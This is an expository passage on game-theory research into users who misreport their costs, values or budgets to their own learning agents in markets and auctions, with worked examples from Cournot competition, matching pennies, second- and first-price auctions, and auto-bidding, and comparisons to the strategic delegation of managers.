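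Kolumbus and Nisan's Theorem 4 shows that users who lie in equilibrium end up with the same payoffs as if they had been honest. It covers all two-by-two games of opposed interests, in which one user does better on one diagonal of the table and the other user does better on the other. Under Theorem 5, honesty is itself stable exactly when swapping the two payoffs in every cell would leave the equilibrium frequencies unchanged. Ordinary matching pennies meets this condition, as does every game of this type in which one user's gain is always the other's loss. The changed version of matching pennies does not, because swapping would move p from 2/3 to 2/5.

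### A dominant strategy worth avoiding

A dominant strategy is an action that is best whatever the other side does. Kolumbus and Nisan give an example where it is a mistake for a user who has one to let the agent find it. The column user's bottom-row payoffs are set at 2 and 1 here, because only the difference between them affects what the agents do.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 3 | 3, 4 |
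| Bottom | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

Bottom earns the row user 1 more than top in either column. Honest agents therefore settle on bottom, to which left is the best reply, and the row user earns 2. (With different constants, this is the game between a seller who can skimp and a buyer who can place a small or large order. Top corresponds to taking care and right to a large order.)

The row user could exaggerate the payoff in the top-left cell, the outcome they like least, by declaring 5 instead of 1. The row agent would then switch to top when the column agent plays left, and the column agent would learn to answer top with right. In the long run, the row agent would play top half the time and the column agent would play left only a quarter of the time.

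| Declared top-left payoffs (row, column) | Frequency of top | Frequency of left | Row user earns | Column user earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 (truth) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 101 and 3.9 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 3.07 | 3.72 |

As the row user's declaration rises without limit against an honest column user, the row user's payoff approaches 3.5, which is their Stackelberg value. The column user can also lie, by declaring a top-left payoff just under 4. The column agent then plays right only if the row agent plays top nearly all the time, and the row agent's play adjusts. Kolumbus and Nisan show that the payoffs approach 3 for the row user and 4 for the column user. The column user's lie lowers the row user's payoff by up to half a point, but both users do much better than if both had been honest.

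Theorem 1 covers any two-player game in which one side has a dominant strategy. That side's user gains by lying if the user can misreport freely enough and if committing first would lead to a different outcome from the honest equilibrium. To do this, the user declares payoffs that make the action worth committing to look dominant. The user's agent learns to play that action regardless of its opponent's play, and the other user's honest agent learns the best reply to it. The theorem also extends to games without a dominant strategy, provided that repeatedly removing actions that are always worse than another leaves a single solution.

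The column user, by contrast, gains nothing by being the only one to lie. When the row user is honest, the row agent plays bottom whatever the column agent does, so the column agent does best by playing left, which it would have learned to do without the lie.

### Who gains and who loses

The three games have different consequences for the users, and in the Cournot game consumers are affected as well.

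| What happens | Users who misreport | The other user | Consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two equal firms lies | Gains | Loses | Gain |
| Both equal firms lie, in equilibrium | Both lose | | Gain |
| A low-cost firm drives out its rival | Gains | Loses its sales | Gain while the rival could return |
| The row user lies in the pennies game | Gains | Unaffected | |
| Both users lie in the pennies game, in equilibrium | No change | | |
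| The row user lies in the dominant-strategy game | Gains | Gains | |
| Both users lie in the dominant-strategy game | Both gain | | |

For the equal firms, consumer surplus (the total amount by which buyers' willingness to pay exceeds the price) rises from 0.056 when both firms are honest to 0.080 when both lie. The firms' combined profit falls from 0.056 to 0.040, so consumers gain more than the firms lose. A rule that forced both firms to be honest would raise the price from 0.60 to 0.67.

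Whether outsiders gain depends on which side of the market they are on. In the Cournot game, lying makes sellers compete harder, but in auctions, where the users are buyers, it can make them compete less. For two bidders with equal values, Kolumbus and Nisan calculate an equilibrium in which the users lie and keep about 89% of the total gains, leaving 11% for the auctioneer.

### Can users predict what the agents will do?

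All five theorems require the agents' average play to have a known limit, and many games don't guarantee one. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that whenever a finite game has more than one coarse correlated equilibrium, there are no-regret agents whose average play never converges. The agents they construct follow a schedule that alternates between reproducing two equilibria. Each stretch is much longer than the last, so the averages keep swinging between the two. If one agent departs from the schedule, the others switch to an ordinary learning rule, which keeps their regret low.

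Commercial agents are unlikely to work like this, but a user who knows the actual algorithms may still be able to predict their play by analysis or simulation. Kolumbus and Nisan do this for auctions and find that users should lie to their agents under second-price rules but not under first-price rules. The learning rule matters less in games with a single equilibrium, because the results hold for any agents that reach the equilibrium of the declared game, even if they do so without minimizing regret.

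The theorems also describe long-run behavior, which can take many rounds to approach. In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulation of the pennies game with honest users, two multiplicative-weights agents kept cycling and never settled on fixed frequencies. Over 50,000 rounds, however, top came up 66.5% of the time and left 40.5%, close to the predicted 66.7% and 40%. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many. A firm that set its output once a week would need about 960 years to play 50,000 rounds. The theory therefore fits advertising auctions better than manufacturing, at least for agents that learn this slowly.

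In the Cournot game, a lone liar gains more from lying in a larger market, even though each user has less influence there. With ten firms whose true cost is ½, honest declarations earn each firm 0.0021. If one firm declares 0.275 and the other nine are honest, its agent produces 0.25 and the others' agents cut their output from 0.045 to 0.025 each. The liar then earns 0.0063, three times its honest profit, because the nine small cuts add up.

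### Lying by trial and error

The user may be the least realistic part of the model. A learning agent does not deliberately punish or reward other agents, so any such strategy has to come from the person who configures it. Kolumbus and Nisan write that such a user needs a "theory of mind" of both their own agent and the rivals' agents, which a shop owner filling in a web form probably doesn't have.

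A user might instead use trial and error, lowering the declared cost, watching profits for a while, and keeping the change if they rise. Firm 1 doesn't need to know firm 2's true cost to do this. When firm 1 declares its own cost truthfully, the slope of its true profit with respect to its declaration is −x₂/9. A slightly lower declaration therefore raises its true profit whenever firm 2 declares a cost between 0 and 0.75, the range in which both firms produce. Firm 1 also doesn't need to know whether it is correcting a flaw in the agent's formula or influencing a rival, because it would see profits rise in either case.

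If the two firms take turns adjusting, starting from the truth, they declare 0.375, then 0.406, then 0.398, and quickly approach 0.4. Tuning can therefore lead the firms into the equilibrium that harms them both, even if neither understands why. In the pennies game, tuning doesn't settle like this. The row user wants to lower their declaration when the column user's is above 1/3 and raise it when it is below. The column user wants to lower theirs when the row user's is below 3 and raise it when it is above. Their declarations therefore circle the equilibrium, much as their agents' play does in the game.

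A trial of misreporting also has to run until the other agent adjusts. When firm 1 lowers its declared cost to 3/8 and its agent raises output to 1/4, firm 2's agent is still producing about 1/6, so firm 1's profit first falls from 0.028 to 0.021. It rises to 0.031 only after firm 2's agent has adjusted. A firm that stopped the trial early would conclude that declaring its true cost was more profitable. The trial may have to run longer with mean-based agents, which can be slow to respond after a long history. The exaggeration in the dominant-strategy game also loses money at first, because the row agent moves to top while the column agent is still playing left.

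Users can discover a profitable lie without understanding how rival agents behave, but they need patience and fairly stable conditions. Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations don't show how often real users find such lies, because they test how agents respond to given declarations and involve no human users.

The incentive to misreport disappears if the rivals' behaviour cannot change. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) gives a more general account of misreporting to one's own software, holding the other users' software fixed. In that setting, firm 1 could not gain by understating its cost, because 1/6 is already the best reply to 1/6.

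### Paying the other side's agent

A user can also influence rival agents by paying them. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024), each user chooses a payment policy that sets how much their agent pays each of the other agents after every possible outcome of a round. The agents then learn as usual, counting the payments as part of their payoffs.

In their example, a prisoner's dilemma, honest agents that make no payments both learn to defect, and each user earns 1/3. If the first agent defects and the second cooperates, the first user gets 2 and the second gets nothing. Suppose the first user instructs their agent to pay the second agent slightly more than 1/3 whenever it cooperates. The second agent then earns more by cooperating, so it learns to cooperate. The first user ends up with nearly 5/3 and the second with slightly more than 1/3.

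Kolumbus and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium of a two-user payment game, neither user is worse off than without payments. A user who was worse off could instruct their agent to hand back whatever it receives and pay nothing else. The agents would then face the original game, and the user would get the original payoff. Users have no such protection when agents can be misinformed. In the Cournot game, a firm can't cancel its rival's lie, which is how both firms end up worse off.

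The protection doesn't extend to third parties. In a second-price auction, the user with the highest value can have their agent pay the others a tiny amount for bidding zero. The bidders then keep almost everything, and the auctioneer's revenue falls to about zero. In a first-price auction between users who value the item at 1 and 0.5, the first user's best one-sided policy is to pay the second 0.25 whenever the second user's agent bids zero. The first user's payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.56, the second's rises from 0 to 0.25, and the auctioneer's revenue falls by more than half. Simulations of 100,000 auctions with a version of multiplicative weights matched the predicted bids.

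Payments require a channel between the agents and may break antitrust law when made between competing firms, whereas a user can misreport using only the form they fill in anyway. Kolumbus and colleagues argue that users need little sophistication to start making payments, because switching to any better policy they find would be enough. They leave open how users would reach an equilibrium or which one they would reach.

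### Would a more cooperative learning rule help?

In a prisoner's dilemma without payments, users of no-regret agents have no reason to lie. An honest rival agent defects whatever happens, so a user does best by letting their own agent defect too. Honesty is stable, but the outcome is poor, so a designer might prefer learning rules that steer all the agents toward the highest total payoff.

Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, prove that this makes honesty unstable. They consider rules that choose a player's actions using only that player's own past actions and payoffs, such as those engineers might install in a wind farm's turbines. If such a rule leads to the highest total payoff in every game where each group of players can affect someone outside it, at least one player has a reason to switch to another rule of the same kind.

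The proof uses a misreport. Take this prisoner's dilemma.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.8 |
| Defect | 0.8, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

If everyone follows the rule, both players cooperate, because 0.5 + 0.5 is the highest total. Suppose the row player keeps the same algorithm but feeds it distorted payoffs, replacing 0.2 with 0.01, 0.5 with 0.02 and 0.8 with 0.9, which leaves their order unchanged. The highest apparent total is then 0.9, when only the row player defects, compared with 0.52 when both cooperate. The algorithms therefore settle on the row player defecting alone, where the true payoffs are 0.8 for the row player and nothing for the column player.

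The distortion works regardless of the rule's details, because an algorithm that receives only its own payoffs cannot distinguish the distorted game from a real one. Shah and Marden suggest that rules that let players communicate or coordinate might be more robust.

Users who can replace their agent's algorithm may gain even more than those who can only misreport to it. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) notes that researchers have paid relatively little attention to whether players benefit from running a given learning algorithm. In *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games*, Bajaj, Das and colleagues (2024) measure the incentive to switch by dividing the most a player could earn with another algorithm by what the current one earns. For two well-known rules, fictitious play and regret matching, this ratio has no upper bound across games. They also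 construct two algorithms that, under mild assumptions, no player gains by abandoning. One assumption is that players observe each other's actions perfectly. Without it, there are games in which no algorithm keeps the ratio within any fixed limit.

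## Is a deliberately wrong objective a form of commitment?

By understating its costs to its agent, a firm profits from having a representative whose goals differ from its own. Economists had a theory of this for human representatives, such as lawyers and managers, long before firms had learning agents.

In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) credit Thomas Schelling (1956, 1960) with first explaining how a bargainer might benefit from the power to limit their own choices. One way to do so is to delegate. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* explains that a player who hands the game to an agent with irreversible instructions has committed to whatever the instructions require. Suppose a buyer could talk the owner of a house down to $280,000. The owner gains by leaving the sale to a lawyer who has no authority to accept less than $300,000, as long as the buyer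 knows this and would rather pay $300,000 than lose the house.

In a 1979 article, Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian studied bargainers who distort their preferences. Suppose two people divide a dollar using the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula that picks the split with the highest product of their utilities. The first person's utility from a share x is x^α, and the second's from the remainder is (1 − x)^β. An exponent of 1 means that the person doesn't mind risk, and a smaller one means that they dislike it. The formula gives the first person

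x = α/(α + β).

A bargainer with an exponent of ½ who faces one with an exponent of 1 gets a third of the dollar by telling the truth and half by claiming not to mind risk. Crawford and Varian showed that this claim is the best one whatever the other side reports, as long as nobody can claim to enjoy risk. A cautious person would do just as well by sending a negotiator who really doesn't mind risk.

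### Paying managers for sales

In the 1980s, John Vickers (1985), Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, and Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, applied the idea to competing firms. In Fershtman and Judd's model, owners want profit but can pay their managers for a mix of profit and sales revenue, with a weight of α on profit and 1 − α on revenue. The owners choose their weights, the managers see both contracts, and then the managers choose quantities. With a price p, a quantity q and a unit cost c, a manager maximises

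α(p − c)q + (1 − α)pq = (p − αc)q.

The weight therefore only scales the cost. If a firm's unit cost is 1/2 and its manager puts a weight of 4/5 on profit, the manager behaves exactly like a profit-maximising manager with a unit cost of 2/5.

Choosing a weight thus amounts to choosing a cost x = αc to declare. When the price is 1 − q₁ − q₂ and both firms produce and declare positive costs, Kolumbus and Nisan's general formula for firm 1's equilibrium declaration is

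x₁ = (8c₁ − 2c₂ − 1)/5.

When both costs are ½, the answer is 2/5, which is also what users of learning agents declare in equilibrium. The weight on profit is then 4/5. If only firm 1 distorts its objective, its best weight is 3/4, and the firms produce the same quantities as if firm 1 announced its output first and firm 2 had to react.

The two models coincide because owners and users have the same true payoffs, can adjust the same number, and make choices that lead to the same equilibrium. Managers who see both contracts play the Nash equilibrium of the game the contracts create. Learning agents never see a rival's declaration, but in this game their average play approaches the same equilibrium.

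The models differ when costs are low. An owner can pay a manager a bonus for each unit sold, which works like a negative cost, but Kolumbus and Nisan's users can't declare negative costs. Huck, Müller and Normann (2000), in *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets*, consider a market where production is free and the price is 60 − q₁ − q₂. In equilibrium, both owners reward their managers as if each unit sold brought in an extra 12. Each firm produces 24 instead of 20, and its profit falls from 400 to 288. A form that rejects negative costs would prevent this, so the firms would earn more and their customers would pay higher prices.

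Fershtman and Judd also find that owners distort their managers' objectives less when they write the contracts before knowing their costs. Suppose each firm's cost is independently 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability, and the managers learn both costs before producing. The equilibrium weight on profit rises from 0.80 to 0.82, because a fixed weight lowers the effective cost most when the true cost is high, which is when the firm gains least from expanding.

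### When firms compete on price

The best distortion reverses when firms sell differentiated goods and compete on price. Suppose firm 1 sells 1 − p₁ + ½p₂ units, firm 2's sales follow the same pattern, and each unit costs ½. A manager or agent who acts on a cost of x₁ sets the price at (1 + ½p₂ + x₁)/2, so a higher x₁ raises the price. Firm 2 then loses fewer customers by charging more, so it raises its price too, which benefits firm 1. Both owners therefore want their manager or agent to act on a cost above the true one.

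| | Competing on quantity | Competing on price |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium weight on profit | 0.80 | 1.14 |
| Effective cost (true cost 0.50) | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Price, without and with distortion | 0.67, 0.60 | 1.00, 1.05 |
| Each firm's profit, without and with distortion | 0.028, 0.020 | 0.250, 0.260 |

A weight above 1 means the manager loses pay for sales that add too little profit. Sklivas says that delegation moves quantity competition towards perfect competition but price competition towards collusion.

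The calculation also applies to no-regret pricing agents, because this price game has social concavity, the property that ensures convergence in the quantity game. Users who tune their agents by trial and error could therefore end up overstating their costs and charging more, without any contact. An outsider might mistake the overstated cost for an ordinary profit margin. The incentive is weak in this example, though. If firm 1 alone overstates its cost, its profit rises only from 0.250 to 0.251, while its honest rival's rises to 0.259.

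### Does the rival have to see the contract?

Delegation is most powerful when everyone knows what the contracts say. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) shows that any Pareto optimal outcome, where nobody can do better without making somebody else worse off, can then become the only equilibrium of the delegation game. For example, the two quantity-setting firms could share the monopoly output and earn 0.031 each. They could also reach this outcome by both declaring a cost of 5/8 to their agents, but each would then gain by declaring less, and a single declared cost can't include the conditions that a contract can.

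Most firms keep such contracts private, however, and the argument for distorting them then seems to fail. Suppose that both managers have a weight of 4/5 on profit and produce 1/5 each. If firm 1's owner secretly switched to paying for profit alone, its manager would cut output to 0.15. Firm 2's manager, unaware of the change, would still produce 1/5, and firm 1's profit would rise from 0.020 to 0.0225. Firm 2's owner has the same incentive to switch, and each owner can work out that the other does, so the only stable expectation is that both managers maximise profit.

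Katz (1991) proves a general version of this result in *Game-Playing Agents*. Unobservable contracts leave the Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged if everybody knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, and that owner and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expects these conditions to fail in most real cases. A clause that deals with risk or effort may then commit the agent as a side effect. For instance, an owner might insure a cautious manager against high costs, so the manager would have less reason to hold back output. Rivals who understand why the clause is useful would expect it without seeing it.

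Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, study games in which players move in turn and the rival can see that a player has hired a delegate but not on what terms. In their example, a proposer splits 6 dollars with a responder by offering either 1 or 5. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who plays in person accepts 1 dollar, so the proposer offers 1. But the responder could hire a delegate who earns a fee only for refusing the low offer or accepting the high one. A proposer who saw this contract would offer 5.

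If the proposer sees the delegate but not the contract, there are two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the proposer would assume that any delegate had a soft contract and would still offer 1 dollar, so the responder hires no one. In the other, the responder hires a delegate, probably on the tough contract, and the proposer offers 5. Koçkesen and Ok find the second more plausible because no responder would pay a delegate just to get the 1 dollar they would be offered without one.

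In an experiment, however, people drew the opposite inference. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, found that responders received less when they used a delegate whose terms proposers could not observe, because proposers thought the delegate was more willing to accept a tough offer. Koçkesen and Ok's argument is also weaker for advertising, where most advertisers use automated bidding for convenience, so a rival who learns that a shop has a bidding agent learns almost nothing about the shop's instructions.

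Even a contract that everyone has seen may be renegotiated. Suppose the proposer offers 1 dollar. Under the contract, the delegate would refuse and collect the fee, so the responder would get nothing and still owe the fee. The responder and the delegate would both be better off if they replaced the contract with one that paid the delegate slightly more than the fee to accept. A proposer who expects this will offer 1 dollar from the start. Koçkesen and Ok assume that such renegotiation cannot happen, and they limit their conclusion to settings where it is costly or restricted.

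Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, describe other situations in which a hidden arrangement still benefits the owner. The benefit depends on whether the owner gives the delegate incentives or instructions, whether the game may be repeated, and how likely the rival is to find out.

### Human managers did not give way

Huck and colleagues tested the theory under favourable conditions, with public contracts. Seventy-two students played owners and managers over fifteen "years". Each year, owners chose between a contract that rewarded profit and one that added a sales bonus. In theory, an owner earns 400 points if neither owner offers the bonus and 450 if only that owner does, because the rival manager then cuts output from 20 to 16.

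The owners chose the bonus in only 16% to 27% of cases, depending on the version of the experiment, and they were right to avoid it. Managers without a bonus did not cut their output when they faced a manager with one, producing between 20.6 and 23.0 on average. In the version with fixed pairs of firms, an owner who was the only one to offer the bonus earned 293 points. Huck and colleagues suggest that the managers without a bonus accepted lower pay rather than let a rival get ahead.

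No-regret agents have no such motive, and they cut output when smaller quantities have earned more. Fershtman and Judd's theory may therefore describe competition between learning agents better than competition between human managers.

### Commitment to a rival that learns

Katz's argument depends on the rival's output staying the same when an owner secretly changes a contract. This holds for a rival who moves once, based only on expectations. Learning agents respond to each other's actions round after round, so a secret change in firm 1's declaration eventually changes firm 2's output too, and the record of play takes the place of a public contract.

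Learning also helps when the follower observes the first move imperfectly. Kyle Bagwell showed in 1995, as Huck and colleagues note, that any noise in this observation can eliminate the advantage of moving first. A follower who is sure what the leader will do treats contrary evidence as an error, so the leader has no reason to make a costly move to influence the follower. A learning agent doesn't start with that certainty, and random noise averages out over many rounds.

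People also respond to persistent behaviour. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which players who always cooperated stabilised cooperation among more self-interested people. But the paper lists as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative.

Renegotiation looks like a bigger problem for software than for managers, because users can change their agents' settings at any moment without anyone's consent. That freedom would destroy the commitment against a rival who thinks ahead. But a no-regret agent reacts only to what has already happened, so the user only has to leave the false declaration in place and doesn't need to be bound to it.

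The user may even profit by abandoning the wrong objective later. Suppose firm 2's agent produces the best reply to firm 1's average output so far, which is roughly how a mean-based agent would behave in this game. For 1,000 rounds, firm 1 understates its cost and its agent produces 1/4. Firm 1 then cuts output to 3/16 and holds it there. Its profit per round jumps from 0.031 to 0.035 and stays above 0.031 for 2,000 rounds, because firm 2's agent still includes the old quantities in its average. The extra profit would disappear sooner if that agent gave more weight to recent rounds.

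Firm 2's user, unlike its agent, can think ahead. If the user suspected that firm 1 would not overproduce forever, they could also declare a low cost to keep their agent from cutting back. If both firms declared 3/8, for example, firm 1 would earn 0.017 per round, compared with 0.028 if both told the truth. Firm 1's lie would then fail in much the same way as the sales bonus did in the experiment.

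## Does it pay to misreport to a bidding agent?

People who bid for themselves should bid their true value in a second-price auction and less than that in a first-price one. When they bid through learning agents, this advice can reverse.

### How a losing agent lowers the price

Kolumbus and Nisan study two users who each declare a value for an item to their own multiplicative-weights agent. The agents then bid against each other in a long series of auctions for identical items. Each agent chooses bids from a grid, such as whole cents, and never bids above the value its user declared.

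Suppose the users declare 1 and 0.5. If both agents bid these values, the first wins every auction and pays 0.5. In simulations, the first agent won nearly every auction but paid only about 0.27 on average.

The price is low because an agent that always loses stops learning. At first both agents bid almost at random, and the lower agent wins a few auctions, mostly with its larger bids. The higher agent soon learns that bids above 0.5 always win, while smaller ones sometimes lose. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that the expected number of times it bids 0.5 or less stays below a fixed limit, however long the series runs. Once the higher agent bids only above 0.5, every bid open to the lower agent earns zero, so the lower agent's weights stop changing. It keeps bidding anything from 0 to 0.5, slightly favoring the bids that won early on, and the higher agent pays whatever the lower one bids. Kolumbus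 and colleagues call this a degree of tacit collusion, though neither agent is trying to cooperate.

A user who values the item at 0.4 can gain by misreporting when they face an honest user who values it at 0.5. If the first user is honest too, they lose almost every auction and earn almost nothing. If they declare a value of 1, their agent wins at an average price of 0.27, and they earn about 0.13 per auction. They lose money whenever the price exceeds 0.4, which happens in at least a fifth of the auctions, but their gains at lower prices more than cover those losses. The item now goes to the user who values it less, which wastes 0.1 of value per auction.

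The second user can't profitably retaliate. To win, they would have to declare more than 1, say 2. The first agent would then lose and bid aimlessly, but its bids would range up to 1 and average about 0.54, more than the item is worth to the second user. The lie is therefore stable, and so is the reverse case, in which the second user exaggerates and the first accepts losing.

Kolumbus and Nisan find that whoever wins should declare as high a value as possible. The winner's agent then initially places a smaller share of its bids in the range where it might lose, so the rival's agent wins fewer early auctions and learns to bid high less often. The loser can declare almost any value that still loses, and the average price is then close to half of that value, so theory gives no firm prediction of the auctioneer's revenue.

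The same pattern appeared in simulations with another standard learning rule and in the generalised second-price auctions that search engines have used to sell several slots. Kolumbus and Nisan expect a smaller revenue loss when there are many advertisers whose values vary, but they think it far from clear that the loss would be small. They note that earlier work found that agents bid truthfully when they begin with a long phase of purely random bids. During that phase, the agent with the lower value wins often enough to learn that bidding its full value is best.

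An auctioneer could also keep the lower bidder learning by occasionally letting it win. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) analyses the cost of doing so. If the lower bidder wins with probability q and the agents' learning rate is η, learning takes on the order of 1/(qη) auctions, and the auctioneer keeps giving up revenue in proportion to q afterwards. If both are 1%, learning would take about 10,000 auctions, ignoring constant factors. Over a million auctions, letting the lower bidder win would cost about as much revenue as the learning period.

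### Why first-price rules favour honesty

In a first-price auction, the user who values the item at 0.4 would lose money by declaring a value of 1. Their agent would learn to bid just above 0.5, the most the rival agent would bid, and the user would lose about 0.1 per auction.

Kolumbus and Nisan's theorem covers two mean-based agents that bid repeatedly for a single item, using fixed values declared by their users. If their bids settle into a stable long-run distribution, the agent with the higher declared value almost always wins, and the average price approaches the lower declared value, to within a few steps of the bidding grid. For the users, this is like a second-price auction in which their declarations are the bids, so any gain from misreporting vanishes in the long run, whatever the other user declares.

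The proof first shows that mean-based agents eventually stop using any bid that never does better than some alternative, and sometimes does worse, against the bids the rival keeps using. Such a bid's total payoff falls further behind in every stretch of play, until it is too low for a mean-based agent to choose the bid. The proof then shows that in a first-price auction this eliminates nearly all bids except those close to the lower value.

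The coarse correlated equilibrium described earlier illustrates this. In it, two bidders who each value the item at 1 both bid 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73. When the rival bids 0, a bid of 0 ties and earns 0.5 on average, while a bid of 0.01 wins outright and earns 0.99. Against the rival's other bids, both 0 and 0.01 lose. Mean-based agents would therefore stop bidding 0, and the rest of the pattern would break down.

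The restriction to mean-based agents matters because other no-regret agents could follow a schedule that reproduces the four-bid pattern. Agents that minimise swap regret would also reach the second-price outcome. Kolumbus and Nisan conjecture from their simulations that the assumption that bids settle down is unnecessary for multiplicative weights. When the two values are equal, though, the bids converge very slowly.

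### Two slots bring the incentive back

Pages often carry more than one ad, and in that case first-price rules no longer guarantee honest reporting. Kolumbus and Nisan study an auction where the top slot gets one click per round and the bottom slot gets half a click. The higher bidder gets the top slot, and each bidder pays their own bid per click. Both users value a click at 1, so the two slots together are worth 1.5 per round.

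With honest users, the agents' bids climb together to about 0.5. At that point the bottom slot at a price of zero is as good as the top slot, so one agent drops its bid to zero and the climb starts again. In simulations where the users declare different values, the agent with the lower declaration w matches the other's bid about w/v of the time, where v is the higher declaration, and bids zero otherwise. It therefore matches less often as v rises. The agent with the higher declaration bids w(1 − ln 2), or 0.31w, on average. Kolumbus and Nisan have no proof of this pattern, but payoffs calculated from it fit the simulations closely.

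A user can therefore declare an enormous value and push the rival's agent into the bottom slot.

| | First user earns | Second user earns | Auctioneer collects | Users' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium of the auction | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 67% |
| Agents, both users honest | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 69% |
| Agents, first user declares a huge value | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 80% |
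| Agents, equilibrium of declarations | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 89% |

In the last row, the second user declares 0.54. They have little at stake, because their agent nearly always takes the bottom slot for free, which is worth 0.5. When it does match a bid of x, a coin toss decides who gets the top slot, and the user earns ¾(1 − x) on average. The expected gain over 0.5 is therefore

(w/v)(¼ − 0.23w),

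which is largest at w = 0.54. The gain is tiny when v is large, but the second user's choice cuts the average price the first user pays from 0.31 to 0.17.

Each user would prefer to be the one who exaggerates. If both declare 4, the same formulas imply that each loses 0.17 per round. Kolumbus and Nisan compare this to a hawk-dove game, where aggression benefits a player only if the other yields, and nothing in the auction determines who yields.

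### A smaller budget that wins more

*Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* considers advertisers who declare a budget or a target instead of a value, and who actually want as much value as possible within that limit. Their agents pursue the same goal, so misreporting can't be a way to correct for a flawed formula, which it was with the average-cost target.

In its main example, two advertisers compete for four search queries under second-price rules. Advertiser 1 has a budget of 20 and advertiser 2 has a budget of 49.

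| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to advertiser 1 | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Value to advertiser 2 | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

Each agent uses uniform bidding, which means it multiplies all its values by a single number to get its bids. This is optimal for these agents in this example. If advertiser 1 honestly declares 20, the agents can settle on multipliers of 0.7 and 0.91. If it declares 10, they settle on 1 and 10/46, or about 0.22.

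| Advertiser 1 declares | Bids for advertiser 1 (queries 1–4) | Bids for advertiser 2 (queries 1–4) | Advertiser 1 wins | Value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.47, 28, 21, 14 | 0.91, 18.2, 22.75, 91 | 1 and 2 | 42.1 | 19.11 |
| 10 | 2.1, 40, 30, 20 | 0.22, 4.35, 5.43, 21.74 | 1, 2 and 3 | 72.1 | 10 |

Under honest reporting, advertiser 1 can't afford query 3, which would cost it another 22.75. Advertiser 2 pays 35 for queries 3 and 4 and can't afford query 2, which would bring its bill to 63. Under the lower declaration, advertiser 2 pays 20 for query 4 and can't afford to win back query 3, which would cost another 30 and put it 1 over its budget.

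Halving the budget helps because, in a second-price auction, the loser's bid sets the winner's cost. Suppose advertiser 1 declared a budget of 10 and still won only queries 1 and 2. For that budget to cover their cost, the rival's multiplier could be at most 10/21, or about 0.48. Advertiser 1 would need a multiplier above 49/90, or about 0.54, to keep the rival from winning query 2. But then advertiser 1 would bid at least 16 on query 3 and the rival at most 12, so advertiser 1 would win that query too. The worse outcome is therefore impossible with the smaller budget.

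The lie improves only on the worst outcome of honest reporting. When advertiser 1 declares its true budget of 20, multipliers of 1 and 20/46 are also stable, and it wins the same three queries for 20. Declaring 10 rules out the bad outcome but wins no more queries than the good one. It also halves what advertiser 1 pays, although advertisers in the model don't care about unspent money.

The guarantee also depends on agents never bidding more than the full value. If they could bid more, multipliers of 0.54 and 1.1 would be stable after the lie, and advertiser 1 would win only query 1, worth 2.1.

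### How general is the problem?

The paper also proves that budgets and targets create the same difficulty in a broad class of auctions. It calls an auction auto-bidding incentive compatible if, in every equilibrium among the agents, an advertiser does at least as well by declaring its true budget or target as by declaring any other. Its impossibility theorem covers auctions, randomised or not, in which an ordinary profit-maximising bidder would bid its true value. These auctions must also always sell the item, treat bidders alike, and keep each bidder's chance of winning the same if every bid doubles. No such auction is auto-bidding incentive compatible when at least two advertisers have budgets or at least two have targets.

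The proof divides the market into infinitely many tiny queries, so that no single query matters much. With two advertisers, the ratio of their multipliers alone then determines who wins what. For honest reporting to be safe, a larger budget must move this ratio in the advertiser's favour, whatever the values of the queries. This requirement determines the price rule, which implies that the chance of winning is c log b + d, where b is the ratio of the two bids. That chance would be negative for small enough b, so no auction can meet the requirement.

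In this model, advertisers can also gain by misreporting in first-price auctions if their agents can choose a separate bid for each query. An agent will then barely outbid its rival on the queries it wants and bid nothing on the rest, so it pays roughly the rival's bid, as under second-price rules. But if first-price agents must use uniform bidding, advertisers can't gain by misreporting. The equilibrium is unique, and each agent's multiplier is the highest that everyone's constraints allow. If one advertiser's budget grows, the old multipliers remain affordable, so all multipliers rise or stay the same. Only the advertiser with the bigger budget can win more, because the others face prices at least as high as before.

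An agent restricted to uniform bidding does not bid optimally in a first-price auction, and an advertiser might get around the restriction by splitting one campaign into several with different budgets.

Honest reporting is also safe in some markets where two advertisers compete closely for every query. Suppose the queries are ordered from lowest to highest by the ratio of advertiser 1's value to advertiser 2's. Honesty is safe if this ratio rises at a steady or slowing rate and advertiser 2's values never fall along that order. Roughly, this means both advertisers want the same queries. The budget example lacks this feature because one advertiser values query 4 five times as much as the other does, but values query 1 only about half as much.

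An earlier paper, *Incentive Mechanism Design for ROI-constrained Auto-bidding* (2020), looks for auction rules that make reporting the true return target a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever other advertisers bid. But its definition of honesty compares reports while holding those bids fixed, so it doesn't rule out lies that benefit an advertiser by changing how rival agents bid. The smaller budget in the example helps in this way.

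### Honesty for pessimists and optimists

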